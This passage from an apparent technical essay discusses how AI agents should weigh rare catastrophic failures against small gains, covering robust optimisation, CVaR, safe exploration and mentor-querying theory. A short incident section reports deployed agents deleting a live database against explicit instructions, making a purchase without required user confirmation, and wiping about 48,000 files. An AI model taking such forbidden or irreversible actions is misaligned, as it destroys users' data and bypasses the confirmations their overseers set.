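Most of these benchmarks are difficult, but models also make mistakes on simple questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96 to 98 percent right on a single try, but their average fell to about 86 percent when they had to be right consistently, over repeated tries and close variants of a question.

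Compounding may explain much of that drop. If a model is right 97 percent of the time and its errors are independent, it will be right four times in a row about 89 percent of the time. The single-try results matter more for near-certain actions. The failure rate on questions that most people would trust a leading model to answer is 2 to 4 percent, which is 20 to 40 times the break-even rate in the running example.

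Kelly and colleagues chose questions that would make a failure surprising, so the results exaggerate how often models fail on easy questions in general. About 73 percent of the wrong answers came from misreading pictures, and extra reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text. An agent that works only with text files would probably do better. But the results are a good reason not to assume that an action that is safe for a person is also safe for an agent.

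### Data deletions by deployed agents

Rabanser and colleagues recount serious errors by AI agents in real use. In 2025, Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database even though its instructions forbade this. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites, made a purchase without getting the required confirmation from its user.

In Grigorev's 2026 case, the agent assumed that an old file listed only duplicate servers, and Grigorev's review didn't catch the error. Asking the agent to estimate its chance of being right probably wouldn't have helped either, because the estimate would have rested on the same assumption.

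The agent that deleted about 48,000 files, as SC Media UK reported, mishandled Windows junctions, which make a folder stored in one place also appear in another. A program that empties what looks like a spare copy can therefore delete the originals. The agent apparently treated the linked folders as ordinary ones. Its record on other repairs would have been little help in predicting this error.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that their tests could have revealed the weakness behind the Replit deletion before release, for instance by checking whether the agent still obeyed a reworded version of the prohibition. That is plausible if the agent often ignores such instructions in circumstances that the testers think to try. If it ignores them once in 1,000 tasks, a test of 130 runs has only a 12 percent chance of catching the problem.

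These incidents don't give a failure rate, because nobody has counted the similar actions that went well. Three disasters in 3,000 comparable clean-ups would be a rate of 0.1 percent, exactly the break-even rate in the running example. Three in 3 million would be 0.0001 percent, and most such actions would be well worth taking. Unreported disasters would raise either rate. A company that runs many agents could work out its own rate from its logs if it recorded uneventful deletions as carefully as disasters.

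## Deciding on a pessimistic failure rate

An agent without a long record can still guard against underestimating the failure rate by deciding as if it were at the high end of the range the agent considers possible. Suppose the agent in the running example thinks the rate lies between 0.02 and 0.15 percent. Acting earns 8 dollars on average at the low end and loses 5 at the high end. Declining is worth zero either way, so an agent that assumes the high end declines.

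An agent's ambiguity set is the set of probability distributions it treats as possible. Distributionally robust optimisation means choosing the decision whose worst expected result across that set is best. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, credit the idea to a 1958 study of how much stock to order when a seller knows only the mean and variance of demand. The method is a compromise between ordinary expected value, which uses a single distribution, and plain robust optimisation, which uses no probabilities and is based only on the worst outcome. Plain robust optimisation would therefore rule out the running example even at a failure rate of one in a billion.

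### Maxmin expected utility

The theory behind this approach grew out of a puzzle about bets. One urn holds 50 red and 50 blue balls, and another holds red and blue balls in unknown proportions. Many people prefer to bet on the first urn, whichever colour wins. No single probability of drawing red from the second urn explains this, because red and blue would each need a probability below 50 percent.

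In 1989, Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, proposed that such people have a whole set C of probability distributions and value an action at

min over P in C of the expected utility under P.

If someone thinks the share of red balls is between 30 and 70 percent, and values money in proportion to its amount, a bet on either colour that pays 100 dollars is worth 30 dollars to them. The same bet on the first urn is worth 50 dollars.

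Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that anyone whose preferences meet a short list of conditions chooses as if following this rule. The most distinctive condition is uncertainty aversion, which means that if two actions seem equally good, choosing between them at random with known odds is at least as good as either. Tossing a fair coin to pick the colour gives a 50 percent chance of winning whatever the second urn holds, so it raises the value of the bet from 30 to 50 dollars. The theorem doesn't determine how large the set should be. If the set contains only one distribution, the rule is the same as ordinary expected utility.

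An action with only two outcomes does worst at the highest failure rate in the set, so applying the rule only requires choosing one pessimistic failure rate.

### Sets based on Kullback-Leibler divergence

A common way to build an ambiguity set is to start from a reference model, here the estimated failure rate, and include every distribution within a certain distance of it. Kullback-Leibler divergence, or relative entropy, is a standard measure of that distance. For an estimated failure rate q and an alternative rate r, it is

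D(r‖q) = r ln(r/q) + (1 − r) ln((1 − r)/(1 − q)).

If r is the true rate, each try provides D nats of evidence for r over q on average. When D is 0.001, 1,000 tries provide one nat, which favours the true rate by about 2.7 to 1. Two rates this close are therefore hard to tell apart with that many tries.

The table shows how far the failure rate in the running example can rise within a radius of 0.001 nats.

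| Estimated failure rate | Highest rate in the set | Average result at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 10.00 dollars |
| 0.0001% | 0.023% | 7.74 dollars |
| 0.01% | 0.082% | 1.83 dollars |
| 0.05% | 0.18% | −7.95 dollars |

When the estimated failure rate is 0.05 percent, the worst case in this set turns an apparent gain of 5 dollars into a loss of about 8. An agent using this set would act only if its estimate were below about 0.016 percent. For the bet that wins or loses 10 dollars, an estimated failure rate of 25 percent can rise only to about 27 percent, which lowers the average gain from 5 dollars to 4.61. Erasing that gain takes a radius of 0.144 nats, over 700 times the 0.00019 nats needed in the running example.

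*Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Gotoh, Kim and Lim, 2025) explains where this difference comes from. For small sets of this kind, the expected result falls in proportion to the standard deviation of the payoffs, by about √(2ε) standard deviations when the Kullback-Leibler radius is ε. The standard deviation is 8.66 dollars for the even bet and about 224 dollars for the running example. The formula gives the correct fall of 39 cents for the even bet. It gives 10 dollars for the running example, which is less than the actual 13 dollars because the approximation doesn't account for how lopsided the payoffs are.

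The rarer the failure, the larger the factor by which its rate can rise within the same radius. An estimate of one in a million can rise more than 200-fold. *Distributional Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification for Rare Events* (Birrell, Dupuis and colleagues, 2019) traces this problem to the definition of Kullback-Leibler divergence, which limits only the average of the log ratio between two models' probabilities. A rare event contributes little to that average. The paper uses a related family, the Rényi divergences, to control large ratios more tightly. Its example is a set of 124 battery failure times, with hardly any data on the very early failures that matter most.

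### A penalty for departing from the estimate

A radius treats every rate inside the set as equally possible and ignores every rate outside it. Hansen and Sargent, in *Risk, ambiguity, and misspecification* (2023), describe a smoother alternative, which economists call multiplier preferences when the distance is relative entropy. The agent considers every failure rate, but adds a penalty that grows with the rate's distance from the estimate. It values the action at

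min over r of [G − r(G + L) + θ D(r‖q)] = −θ ln[(1 − q)e^(−G/θ) + q e^(L/θ)].

Here θ is the penalty in dollars per nat, and a lower θ means more caution. The table applies the formula to the running example at an estimated failure rate of 0.05 percent.

| Penalty per nat | Failure rate that gives the minimum | Value of acting |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 dollars | 0.082% | 3.51 dollars |
| 10,000 dollars | 0.136% | 1.41 dollars |
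| 5,000 dollars | 0.37% | −5.95 dollars |

In the middle row, the action loses 3.58 dollars on average at a failure rate of 0.136 percent, and the penalty adds back 4.99 dollars. The agent stops acting when θ falls below about 7,900 dollars per nat. Even when θ is 5,000 dollars per nat, the 10-dollar bet loses less than a cent of its 5-dollar value.

The penalty and the radius are closely related. For instance, a penalty of 10,000 dollars per nat gives the same worst-case rate as a radius of 0.0005 nats. *Robust Control and Model Misspecification* (Hansen, Sargent and colleagues, 2006) relates several versions of this problem to one another and to Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule.

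Hansen and Sargent also distinguish doubt about which of several models is right from doubt about whether any of them is, and they give each its own penalty. An agent may be unsure whether its failure rate is 0.05 or 0.1 percent. It may also suspect that it has misread the situation and that neither figure applies. A single penalty that allows for only a small range around these figures can easily fail to account for the second doubt.

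### The largest error a decision survives

Info-gap theory, which Ben-Haim developed, avoids fixing a radius in advance. Technion's *Info-gap Theory of Decision* describes its central question as how far data and models can be wrong before an action stops giving an adequate result. If the agent requires an average result of at least R dollars, the largest error it can tolerate in the failure rate is

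(G − R)/(G + L) − estimated failure rate.

If the agent only needs to break even, the margins are those worked out earlier, 0.05 percentage points for the running example and 25 for the even bet. The running example's margin falls to 0.03 points if the agent needs to gain 2 dollars on average, and to zero if it needs the full 5.

The agent still has to judge whether an error of 0.05 points is likely, and the theory includes no method for doing so. Ben-Haim acknowledged this. *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2011), from a website critical of the theory, quotes him writing in 1994 that the tolerance "has no connotation of likelihood".

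*Frequently Asked Questions about Info-Gap Decision Theory*, from the same website, argues that the method is actually a maxmin rule. This holds in the running example, where the action tolerates an error of 0.05 points exactly when its worst average result, over all rates within 0.05 points of the estimate, is not a loss.

One objection on the same page is that the tolerance is local, since it measures distance from the estimate. If an overconfident agent lowers its estimate from 0.05 to 0.01 percent without new evidence, its tolerance rises from 0.05 to 0.09 percentage points and the action looks more robust. Any radius around the estimate has the same weakness.

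### Conditional value at risk

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average loss over a stated worst fraction of outcomes. At a failure rate of 0.05 percent, the worst 1 percent of outcomes in the running example consists of all the failures and, for the remaining 0.95 percent, successes. The average loss is

(0.05 × 9,990 − 0.95 × 10) / 1 = 490 dollars.

Deo (2025), in *EVT-Based Rate-Preserving Distributional Robustness for Tail Risk Functionals*, gives the standard general formula. For a random loss Z and a worst fraction β,

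CVaR = min over u of {u + E[max(Z − u, 0)]/β}.

In the running example, the minimum is at u = −10, which is the result of a success, and the formula again gives −10 + 500 = 490 dollars.

Kuhn and colleagues explain that CVaR, like other coherent risk measures, is also a worst-case expectation. The CVaR of the worst 1 percent is the highest expected loss among all distributions that make no outcome more than 100 times as likely as the reference model does. The worst of these distributions raises the failure rate from 0.05 percent to 5 percent, at which the action loses 490 dollars on average.

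An agent that acts only when this CVaR is not a loss would therefore accept the running example only if it failed at most once in 100,000 tries. It would also reject the even bet, which loses 10 dollars in each of its worst 1 percent of outcomes. To accept the running example at a failure rate of 0.05 percent, the agent would have to average over at least the worst half of outcomes. In practice, CVaR works better as a limit, or as one penalty to weigh against the average gain.

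A limit on CVaR doesn't remove the need for a good estimate. Suppose the agent accepts any action with an estimated CVaR below 500 dollars. It accepts the running example, estimated at 490 dollars, but if the true failure rate is 0.2 percent, the true CVaR is 1,990 dollars. Gotoh and colleagues warn about this sensitivity to model error. One remedy is to use the highest CVaR over an ambiguity set, which is about 1,785 dollars with the radius of 0.001 nats.

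*Algorithmic Insurance* (Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki, 2021) applies CVaR to programs that read mammograms. A missed cancer that leads to a lawsuit costs close to a million dollars on average, while a false alarm costs about 1,200 dollars in follow-up care. If every missed cancer led to such a payment, calling a patient healthy would have a break-even failure rate of about 0.12 percent, almost the same as in the running example. In the case study, the decision threshold that maximised accuracy had a CVaR 77 percent higher than the lowest achievable in screening, and 297 percent higher in diagnosis. But accuracy counts both kinds of error equally, so a threshold based on expected cost should also beat the accuracy-maximising one. The figures are therefore stronger evidence for considering costs than for preferring CVaR to expected value.

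### Failures that have never happened

This caution can vanish if the estimated failure rate is zero. An agent that has succeeded on all 1,000 tries and estimates its failure rate by dividing failures by tries predicts a gain of 10 dollars in every outcome, so its CVaR over the worst 1 percent of outcomes is also a gain of 10 dollars.

A Kullback-Leibler set doesn't help when the estimated failure rate is zero. As Birrell and colleagues note, the divergence is infinite if the alternative model allows an outcome that the reference model rules out. A set with any finite radius therefore excludes every failure rate above zero. The agent would treat the action as safer than one with an estimated failure rate of one in a million, although the estimate of zero may only reflect fewer tries.

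Putting the estimate first in the formula avoids this, because the divergence from an estimate of zero to a rate r is then −ln(1 − r), which is finite. With a radius of 3/n after n successes, the set contains almost exactly the failure rates that the rule of three allows. Starting from a small positive estimate, such as one from a Bayesian prior, also avoids the problem.

Another option is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. If distance is the difference in dollars between two outcomes, a radius of 1 dollar lets the failure rate rise by 0.01 percentage points in the running example, even from zero, and by 5 points in the even bet. Both changes lower the average result by exactly 1 dollar, so this kind of set penalizes near-certain small-gain actions no more than ordinary bets.

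### The charge of excessive caution

Robust methods can give up a lot to avoid an unlikely bad case. Suppose the agent is 99 percent sure that the action fails 0.05 percent of the time and thinks there is a 1 percent chance that it fails 0.2 percent of the time. The average failure rate is 0.0515 percent, so the action earns about 4.85 dollars on average. A robust agent with both rates in its ambiguity set still declines, just as it would if it were certain of the higher rate. Declining has the higher expected value only if the chance of the higher rate is more than one in three.

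Gotoh and colleagues reply that judging whether caution is worth its cost requires measuring its benefit. They recommend comparing the average cost of each decision with its sensitivity to model error. Declining either the running example or the even bet gives up 5 dollars of expected gain, but declining the running example removes a standard deviation of 224 dollars, while declining the even bet removes one of less than 9 dollars. Caution is therefore much better value in the running example, though this comparison alone doesn't show that it is worth 5 dollars.

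Caution can also sacrifice little when an agent can adjust its decision gradually. *The Price of Distributional Robustness in Linear Quadratic Control* (Martin and Belgioioso, 2026) studies controllers that steer a system with imperfect knowledge of the disturbances. The performance loss relative to a controller that knows the true distribution grows at most linearly with the radius when the radius is small, and at most quadratically beyond that. When an agent can only act or decline, the loss jumps instead. If the estimate of 0.05 percent is right, caution costs the agent nothing up to a radius of about 0.00019 nats, and the full 5 dollars beyond it.

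Deo proves a more serious version of the criticism for losses of varying size. If the reference model is fat-tailed, some common divergence sets, such as those based on chi-squared (the average squared relative change in probability), exaggerate the tail risk by a factor that grows without limit further into the tail. The worst-case risk grows at least roughly as fast as the true tail risk raised to some power above 1. If that power were 1.5, a tail loss of $1,000 would become about $32,000, and a loss of $1 million would become $1 billion. When the tail is light, these sets still inflate the risk by at least a constant factor. Wasserstein sets also exaggerate the risk, more severely when the reference tail is lighter.

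In the running example the loss can't exceed 9,990 dollars, so no set of models can inflate it without limit. An insurer or an option seller may have no such cap, so this can happen to them. Deo estimates the shape of the tail from moderately rare losses, extends it to the extreme ones, and excludes any model with a heavier tail. On Danish fire losses and stock returns, this gave much less conservative figures than the usual sets did, without understating the risk. But the protection depends on estimating the tail's shape well, because the method excludes the heavier tails that would hurt the agent most.

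*On Over-Conservatism under Low-Probability Extreme Events* (Shen, Su and colleagues, 2026) found a similar exaggeration in plans for wind, solar and battery capacity. In its simplest example, demand is between 1 and 2 units 99 percent of the time and 4 units the other 1 percent. A Wasserstein set with a radius of 0.15 allows 7.5 percentage points of probability to move from a demand of 2 to 4, which raises the chance of the extreme event from 1 to 8.5 percent. The planner then builds 1.5 units of extra capacity instead of 0.5.

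The solution adds a Kullback-Leibler term to the distance, so that multiplying a small probability uses up more of the radius. In the example, this lowers the extreme event's worst-case probability to 4.8 percent. The results below are from a model of a small power grid, based on ten years of weather and demand data.

| | Wasserstein set | With the Kullback-Leibler term |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case chance of the extreme event (2.2% in the data) | 15.0% | 7.5% |
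| Battery storage built | 55 MWh | 28 MWh |
| Daily cost on normal days in the test data | 159,800 yuan | 146,200 yuan |
| Demand unmet on an extreme day in the test data | 166.4 MWh | 165.2 MWh |

The less cautious plan was about 8.5 percent cheaper on normal days and no less reliable on extreme ones, which is good evidence that the original set was wasteful in this case. But with the added term, the method again leaves out unrecorded failures. Shen and colleagues prove that any scenario missing from the reference data keeps a probability of zero, so the possibility of a worse drought of wind and sun than any on record does not affect the expected costs.

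### Choosing the radius

A common approach is to make the set large enough to contain the true distribution with, say, 95 percent confidence. Gotoh and colleagues see no reason why that confidence level should lead to good decisions, since it ignores what the agent could gain or lose. Other methods choose the radius that gives the best results on data held back for testing.

Both methods can fail when the record contains no failures. Shen and colleagues set their radius by bootstrapping, which means drawing many new samples from the data and measuring how far they fall from the original. If an agent does this with 1,000 successes, every new sample also consists entirely of successes, so the distance and the radius are both zero. Tuning on held-back data has a similar flaw, because a few hundred held-back actions often contain no failures either, and then the agent that acts most freely looks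 best. The lack of recorded failures makes the radius too small, just as it makes the estimated failure rate too low.

Collecting enough data to justify a small radius is slow. To act when it estimates a failure rate of 0.05 percent, the agent needs a radius below 0.00019 nats. If the true rate were 0.1 percent, the agent would need about 5,200 tries on average to collect one nat of evidence against that estimate.

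For predictions by machine-learning models, the radius may have no sound basis. Kurtz and van Parys (2026), in *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization*, point out that such predictions are often accurate, but researchers can rigorously rule out only enormous errors, so a set large enough to be safe is too large to be useful. They propose comparing each decision with what an agent would do if it knew how large the error can be but not its direction, and keeping the shortfall small for every possible size of error.

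Suppose the estimate of 0.05 percent could be off by as much as 0.12 percentage points, so that the true rate could be as high as 0.17 percent. Acting then loses 7 dollars on average in the worst case, and the three rules compare as follows:

- A maxmin agent declines, because a worst case of zero is better than losing 7 dollars.
- Minmax regret compares each choice with the best choice at the true rate. Declining could forgo 10 dollars if the action never fails, while acting could lose 7, so this agent acts.
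- Kurtz and van Parys's rule, in its simplest form, declines. The better-informed agent would act if it knew the error was zero, so declining falls short by at most 5 dollars. It would decline if it knew the error could reach 0.12 points, so acting falls short by up to 7.

As the largest possible error grows, an agent stops acting at 0.05 points under maxmin, 0.1 points under the new rule and 0.15 points under minmax regret. Kurtz and van Parys criticise minmax regret because it can be more optimistic than trusting the prediction. Their new rule doesn't require a probability for each size of error, but the largest possible error still determines the answer in this yes-or-no choice.

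Hansen and Sargent suggest a more practical check, which is to ask whether the worst-case probabilities implied by a given penalty are plausible. In the running example, a penalty of 5,000 dollars per nat implies a failure rate of 0.37 percent. If the agent has failed twice in 3,000 comparable tries, that rate is hard to believe, because it would have produced about 11 failures, so the penalty makes the agent too cautious. The check converts an abstract penalty into a failure rate that the agent can compare with its records and with the ways it might have misread the situation. For an action with only two possible results, the agent could skip the divergence and choose the pessimistic rate directly.

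### When declining is also dangerous

Declining often has risks of its own, although we have so far treated it as worth exactly zero. Suppose an agent can install a security update that saves 10 dollars of work but has an estimated 0.05 percent chance of causing 9,990 dollars of damage. Skipping the update leaves an estimated 0.04 percent chance of a break-in that costs 10,000 dollars. By these estimates, installing gains 5 dollars on average and skipping loses 4.

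Whether the cautious agent installs the update depends on which estimates it doubts. With a radius of 0.001 nats around each estimate, the chance of damage can rise to about 0.18 percent and the chance of a break-in to about 0.16 percent. The worst average loss is then about 8 dollars for installing and about 16 for skipping, so the agent installs. If it applies the ambiguity set only to the update and uses its original estimate of the break-in risk, the loss is still 8 dollars for installing but only 4 for skipping, so it skips the update.

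Under maxmin, the agent also evaluates each option at its own worst failure rate, even if the two worst rates can't occur together. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* contrasts this rule with a stricter one, under which an action counts as better only if its expected utility is at least as high under every distribution in the set. If the agent's errors about the two risks were unrelated, neither option would pass the stricter test. But if the same mistake would raise both failure rates equally, for instance because the whole system is more fragile than the agent thinks, installing stays about 9 dollars ahead however large the mistake is, so the agent could choose it confidently without knowing either rate well.

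People tend to record the damage done by actions more carefully than the damage done by inaction. If nobody has recorded break-ins caused by skipped updates, the agent may estimate that risk at zero, and a Kullback-Leibler set will keep it at zero. Skipping the update then looks safe, and the cautious agent will skip it every time.

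## Exploring safely when one failure cannot be undone

An agent that declines every doubtful action never finds out which ones were safe, but if it tries them, it may learn how large a loss can be only after incurring it. Safe exploration is the area of machine learning that studies how an agent can try some doubtful actions while limiting the risk of such a loss.

Most learning algorithms with proven guarantees try more or less every behaviour and keep what works, as Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) point out in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. This is sensible in a game that restarts after each loss, or for a rich agent in the running example, which can pay for its first failure and learn from it. But an agent that can't survive the loss has no chance to use what it learned.

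Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call the simplest form of this problem the "Heaven or Hell" problem. One of two actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent can't tell which is which. No algorithm can guarantee a good result without some knowledge of the environment or help from someone who has it.

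### A budget for expected cost

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes the state of its surroundings, acts, receives a reward and moves to a new state. It gradually adjusts its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, to collect more reward. The standard mathematical model of this is a Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the present state and the action. A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost for unwanted events, such as collisions, and a limit d on that cost. The agent looks for the policy π that solves

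maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d,

where J is the expected total reward and J_C the expected total cost. Both totals usually shrink the weight of each later step by a factor γ, slightly below 1.

The limit applies to an average. Suppose the agent in the running example takes 1,000 actions, and each failure counts as 1 toward a limit of 1. A failure rate of 0.1 percent meets the limit exactly, but the agent has a 63 percent chance of failing at least once. A limit of this kind suits losses the agent can recover from better than a loss it cannot undo.

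A limit on cost spares the designer from deciding how much reward one unit of cost is worth, which is easy to get wrong. In one experiment in *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017), a simulated four-legged robot earned reward for running in a wide circle and incurred a cost for leaving a safe zone. The robot incurred very high costs when the penalty was 1 per unit of cost, and never learned to earn any reward when the penalty was 5.

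### Constrained Policy Optimization

The algorithm that Achiam and colleagues proposed instead was the first general method for training neural networks to stay near such a limit throughout training. It is now mostly of historical interest, though researchers still build on it. It repeats five steps:

1. Run the current policy and record what happens.
2. Estimate from the record how far the cost is from the limit, and how small changes to the policy would affect reward and cost.
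3. Find the change that raises the estimated reward most while keeping the estimated cost within the limit and the new policy close to the old one. Closeness here means an average Kullback-Leibler divergence of at most δ between the two policies' choices.
4. If no such change exists, change the policy only to reduce the cost.
5. Shrink the change until the estimates from the record satisfy both conditions, then start again.

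Step 3 requires the cost of a policy that the agent has never run. Data from the old policy can't supply it, as *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) explains, so the algorithm uses a substitute that is accurate only for small changes. Achiam and colleagues prove that the new policy's cost exceeds the limit by at most

√(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)²,

where ε is the largest difference, in any state, that letting the new policy choose one action would make to the expected long-run cost. If γ is 0.99 and δ is 0.01, the bound is 1,400 times ε. With a cost of at most 1 per step, the discounted total can never exceed 100 anyway, so the guarantee is empty unless ε is below about 0.07.

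The algorithm did much better than this in practice. In the simplest simulated tasks, the measured cost settled almost exactly at the limit, while a rival method often overshot or undershot it.

If a policy uses its whole budget, even slight overconfidence in a low cost estimate can put it over. If the record from step 1 contains no failures, and the agent has no earlier failures to draw on, the estimated cost is zero and only the reward guides the next change. At a failure rate of 0.2 percent, a record of 500 actions has a 37 percent chance of containing no failures. Records with a few failures also cause trouble, because step 5 accepts changes whose cost looks low in the sample. The algorithm therefore tends to pick changes whose cost it has underestimated, as does any agent that chooses among noisy estimates.

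Achiam and colleagues knew the estimates would be off, so they built in a safety margin. They added the probability of soon entering an unsafe state to the cost of each step, which helped in their experiments. But the model that estimated this probability was also learned from the agent's experience, and an agent that has never been in an unsafe state has little to learn it from.

Later guarantees can be stronger but still fail to rule out violations at the start of learning. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, with high probability, an agent stops violating its constraints after an initial learning phase. The violations during that phase add up to no more than a fixed amount, however long the agent runs. This is a strong guarantee for harms the agent can survive, but a failure that can happen only once may well happen during the initial phase.

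### How often trained agents break their limits

In *CRAX* (2026), Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues trained seven safe-learning methods on eight simulated robot tasks, for 500 million steps each. No method was best on every task, and learning to act safely from camera images remained largely unsolved. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that, in another set of simulated tasks, most algorithms struggled to find a consistently safe policy because agents tend to stay around the safety limit.

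The standard for "safe" is lenient in these tests. Tomilin and colleagues call a policy safe if its average cost over 128 test episodes is below 25, so where each collision with an obstacle adds 1 to the cost, a robot could hit obstacles 24 times per episode and pass. *CSPO* (2026) reports how often the average cost of a training round exceeds the limit, but excludes the first 30 percent of training. These are reasonable ways to compare algorithms in a simulator, where a crash does no damage, but they don't measure the chance of a single irreversible failure.

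*SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) counts the episodes in which a robot breaks a safety rule at least once. It includes OpenVLA-7B, an openly available model from 2024 that turns camera images and written instructions into robot arm movements. The model broke the most frequently violated rule in 12.5 percent of episodes in one set of simulated tasks and 13 percent in another, and it never broke some of the other rules. Even 12.5 percent is 125 times the break-even failure rate in the running example, but most violations of this kind, such as pressing on something too hard, are not disasters. OpenVLA also learned by copying demonstrations and had no cost limit during training, so its results are weak evidence of how well constrained training works.

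### Staying where return is possible

*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) describes an agent that may explore only in ways that would let it return to its starting point, with at least a chosen probability, if someone recalled it at a random moment. A careful skier avoids a slope that ends in a valley with no lift for the same reason.

The agent must be able to find its way back using what it knows. Suppose it has two equally likely maps, and the only path home goes left on one and up on the other. A path home certainly exists, but the agent may go the wrong way. Averaging the maps doesn't help. If a door on the way home is equally likely to be open or locked for good, the average map shows a door that opens on half of all tries. On that map, an agent that keeps trying always gets through eventually, but in reality it has a 50 percent chance of being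 trapped.

Deciding whether a safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known method is efficient in every case. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore use a stricter test that a computer can run quickly. It subtracts a penalty for each uncertain move, so the agent sometimes refuses safe moves. They simulated a rover exploring two square kilometres of Mars for 15,000 steps and measured how much it reduced its uncertainty about the terrain.

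| Required chance of being able to return | Reduction in uncertainty (entropy) |
|---|---|
| 98% | 7,680 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
| 70% | 35,975 |
| No requirement | 3,214 |

The rover with no return requirement learned the least because it soon got stuck in a crater. A rover that required a 98 percent chance of return but used the average map did just as badly. Caution doesn't always conflict with learning, because an agent that is stuck learns nothing more. But a 98 percent chance of return still leaves a 2 percent chance of being stranded, which is 20 times the break-even failure rate in the running example. On this terrain, requiring a 100 percent chance made exploration impossible.

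The method can work without a known map, but it needs sound beliefs about how the world works. The simulated rover's beliefs included that it could climb slopes of up to 5 degrees and descend slopes of up to 45, along with satellite measurements of the terrain and their accuracy. If the real ground included soft sand that these beliefs left out, the true chance of return could be far below 98 percent. Grigorev's agent would have had the same problem with this method, because it wrongly believed the deletion was harmless.

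One way to rely less on such beliefs is to start from states already known to be safe and expand from there, as *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) does. In *When to Ask for Help* (2022), Xie, Tajwar and colleagues have the agent learn which states are irreversible and call for help when it ends up in one, for instance after a robot arm has pushed an object off the table. This works because a person can put the object back, but nobody can restore a deleted database that has no backup.

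### Pessimism about failures that have never happened

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an idealised agent that can avoid a kind of disaster nobody has ever seen or defined. The agent starts with many world-models, each of which predicts the results of any action, and updates its belief in each one with Bayes' rule. At every step it selects models in order of probability, starting with the most probable, until they cover a fixed share β of its belief, such as 95 percent. It then picks the policy whose lowest expected reward across those models is highest. This is the maxmin rule described earlier, with an ambiguity set that changes as evidence comes in.

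Such an agent would rarely try anything new, so it can also ask a mentor to act in its place. To decide whether to ask, it draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs and calculates the value that mentor would achieve in that world. It asks if this value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if that worst-case value is zero.

Two results concern performance. The agent's expected reward eventually becomes at least as good as the mentor's, and the probability of asking falls towards zero. Cohen and Hutter give no rate for either. Their safety theorem says that for an event E that has never happened, the probability that the agent never causes it for the first time is at least

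1 − (1 − β) / (c_E w(μ)).

Here w(μ) is the agent's initial belief in the true world-model μ, and c_E compares this with its initial belief in a "twin" model, which makes the same predictions until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. As long as E hasn't happened, no evidence can favour the true model over the twin. If β is high enough, the twin stays in the set, so any action that causes E has a worst-case value of zero, and the agent chooses something else or asks the mentor. A Kullback-Leibler set built around a record without failures leaves out the possibility that E ends all future reward.

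The required pessimism can be extreme. If the agent gives the true model an initial probability of 1 percent and its twin a thousandth of that, a 99 percent guarantee needs a β of 99.99999 percent. With β at 95 percent, the formula guarantees nothing. Having the mentor act for a long time before the agent takes over would help, because it raises the agent's belief in the true model. The theorem also assumes that the collection includes the true model, and computing the agent's beliefs is infeasible for any rich collection.

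The protection covers only an event's first occurrence. Once the mentor has caused the event, the twin's prediction has proved wrong, so the twin drops out and the agent relies on ordinary evidence. If the agent is 95 percent pessimistic and begins undecided between failure rates of 0.05 and 0.2 percent, it declines the action until the mentor has succeeded about 2,000 times in a row, which, as calculated earlier, favours the lower rate by 20 to 1. If the true rate is 0.2 percent, the chance of such a misleading run is about 2 percent.

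### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

Plaut, Zhu and Russell let the agent ask a mentor what to do, without requiring it to weigh every possible world. In each round, the agent either acts or asks, and each choice has some probability of avoiding catastrophe. The agent's chance of survival is the product of these probabilities. Its regret is the mentor's chance of survival minus its own.

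Their first theorem shows that, in general, if the share of rounds in which the agent asks falls towards zero, its worst-case regret approaches 1, even when the mentor is perfectly safe. In the proof, many tiny risks add up. Suppose situations come in 10,000 kinds, and the right action in one kind reveals nothing about the others. An agent that faces a million situations but has asked about only a few hundred kinds must guess in nearly all of them and is wrong about half the time. In the theorem's construction, a wrong guess may carry an average risk of only 1 in 40,000, but after half a million wrong guesses, the chance of survival is about 4 in a million.

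The positive theorem requires the mentor's policy to belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn when mistakes are harmless. It also requires an assumption called local generalization. If x is the present situation and x′ is an earlier one, doing in x what the mentor did in x′ can change the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most

L × (distance between x and x′),

for some constant L. The algorithm follows from this. An ordinary learning method proposes an action, and the agent looks for the most similar situation in which the mentor took that action. If even that one is too far away, the agent asks and remembers the answer. Otherwise it acts, apart from occasional random questions that keep the learning method up to date. If L is 1 and the agent can accept an added risk of 0.1 percentage points, "too far" means a distance of more than 0.001.

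The agent uses only the mentor's answers, not the results of its own actions, so a long run of lucky successes can't make it more confident. This removes one of the main causes of overconfidence about near-certain, small-gain actions.

Under these assumptions, if each situation is described by n numbers, the agent's regret (its extra risk over all T rounds) falls towards zero roughly in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+1)) as T grows. The number of questions it asks grows roughly in proportion to T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), which is slower than T, so the share of rounds in which it asks also falls towards zero.

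In the sequel, the agent must also earn reward, its actions can change which situations come next, and it cannot start over. Some earlier work evaluated an agent only from the situation it had reached, so an agent that had chosen Hell counted as a success if it did as well there as anyone could. Plaut and colleagues define regret by comparing the total rewards of the agent and the mentor from the same starting point, so every later step in Hell counts against the agent. They prove that the regret and the number of questions both grow roughly in proportion to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), so the average regret per step approaches zero as T grows.

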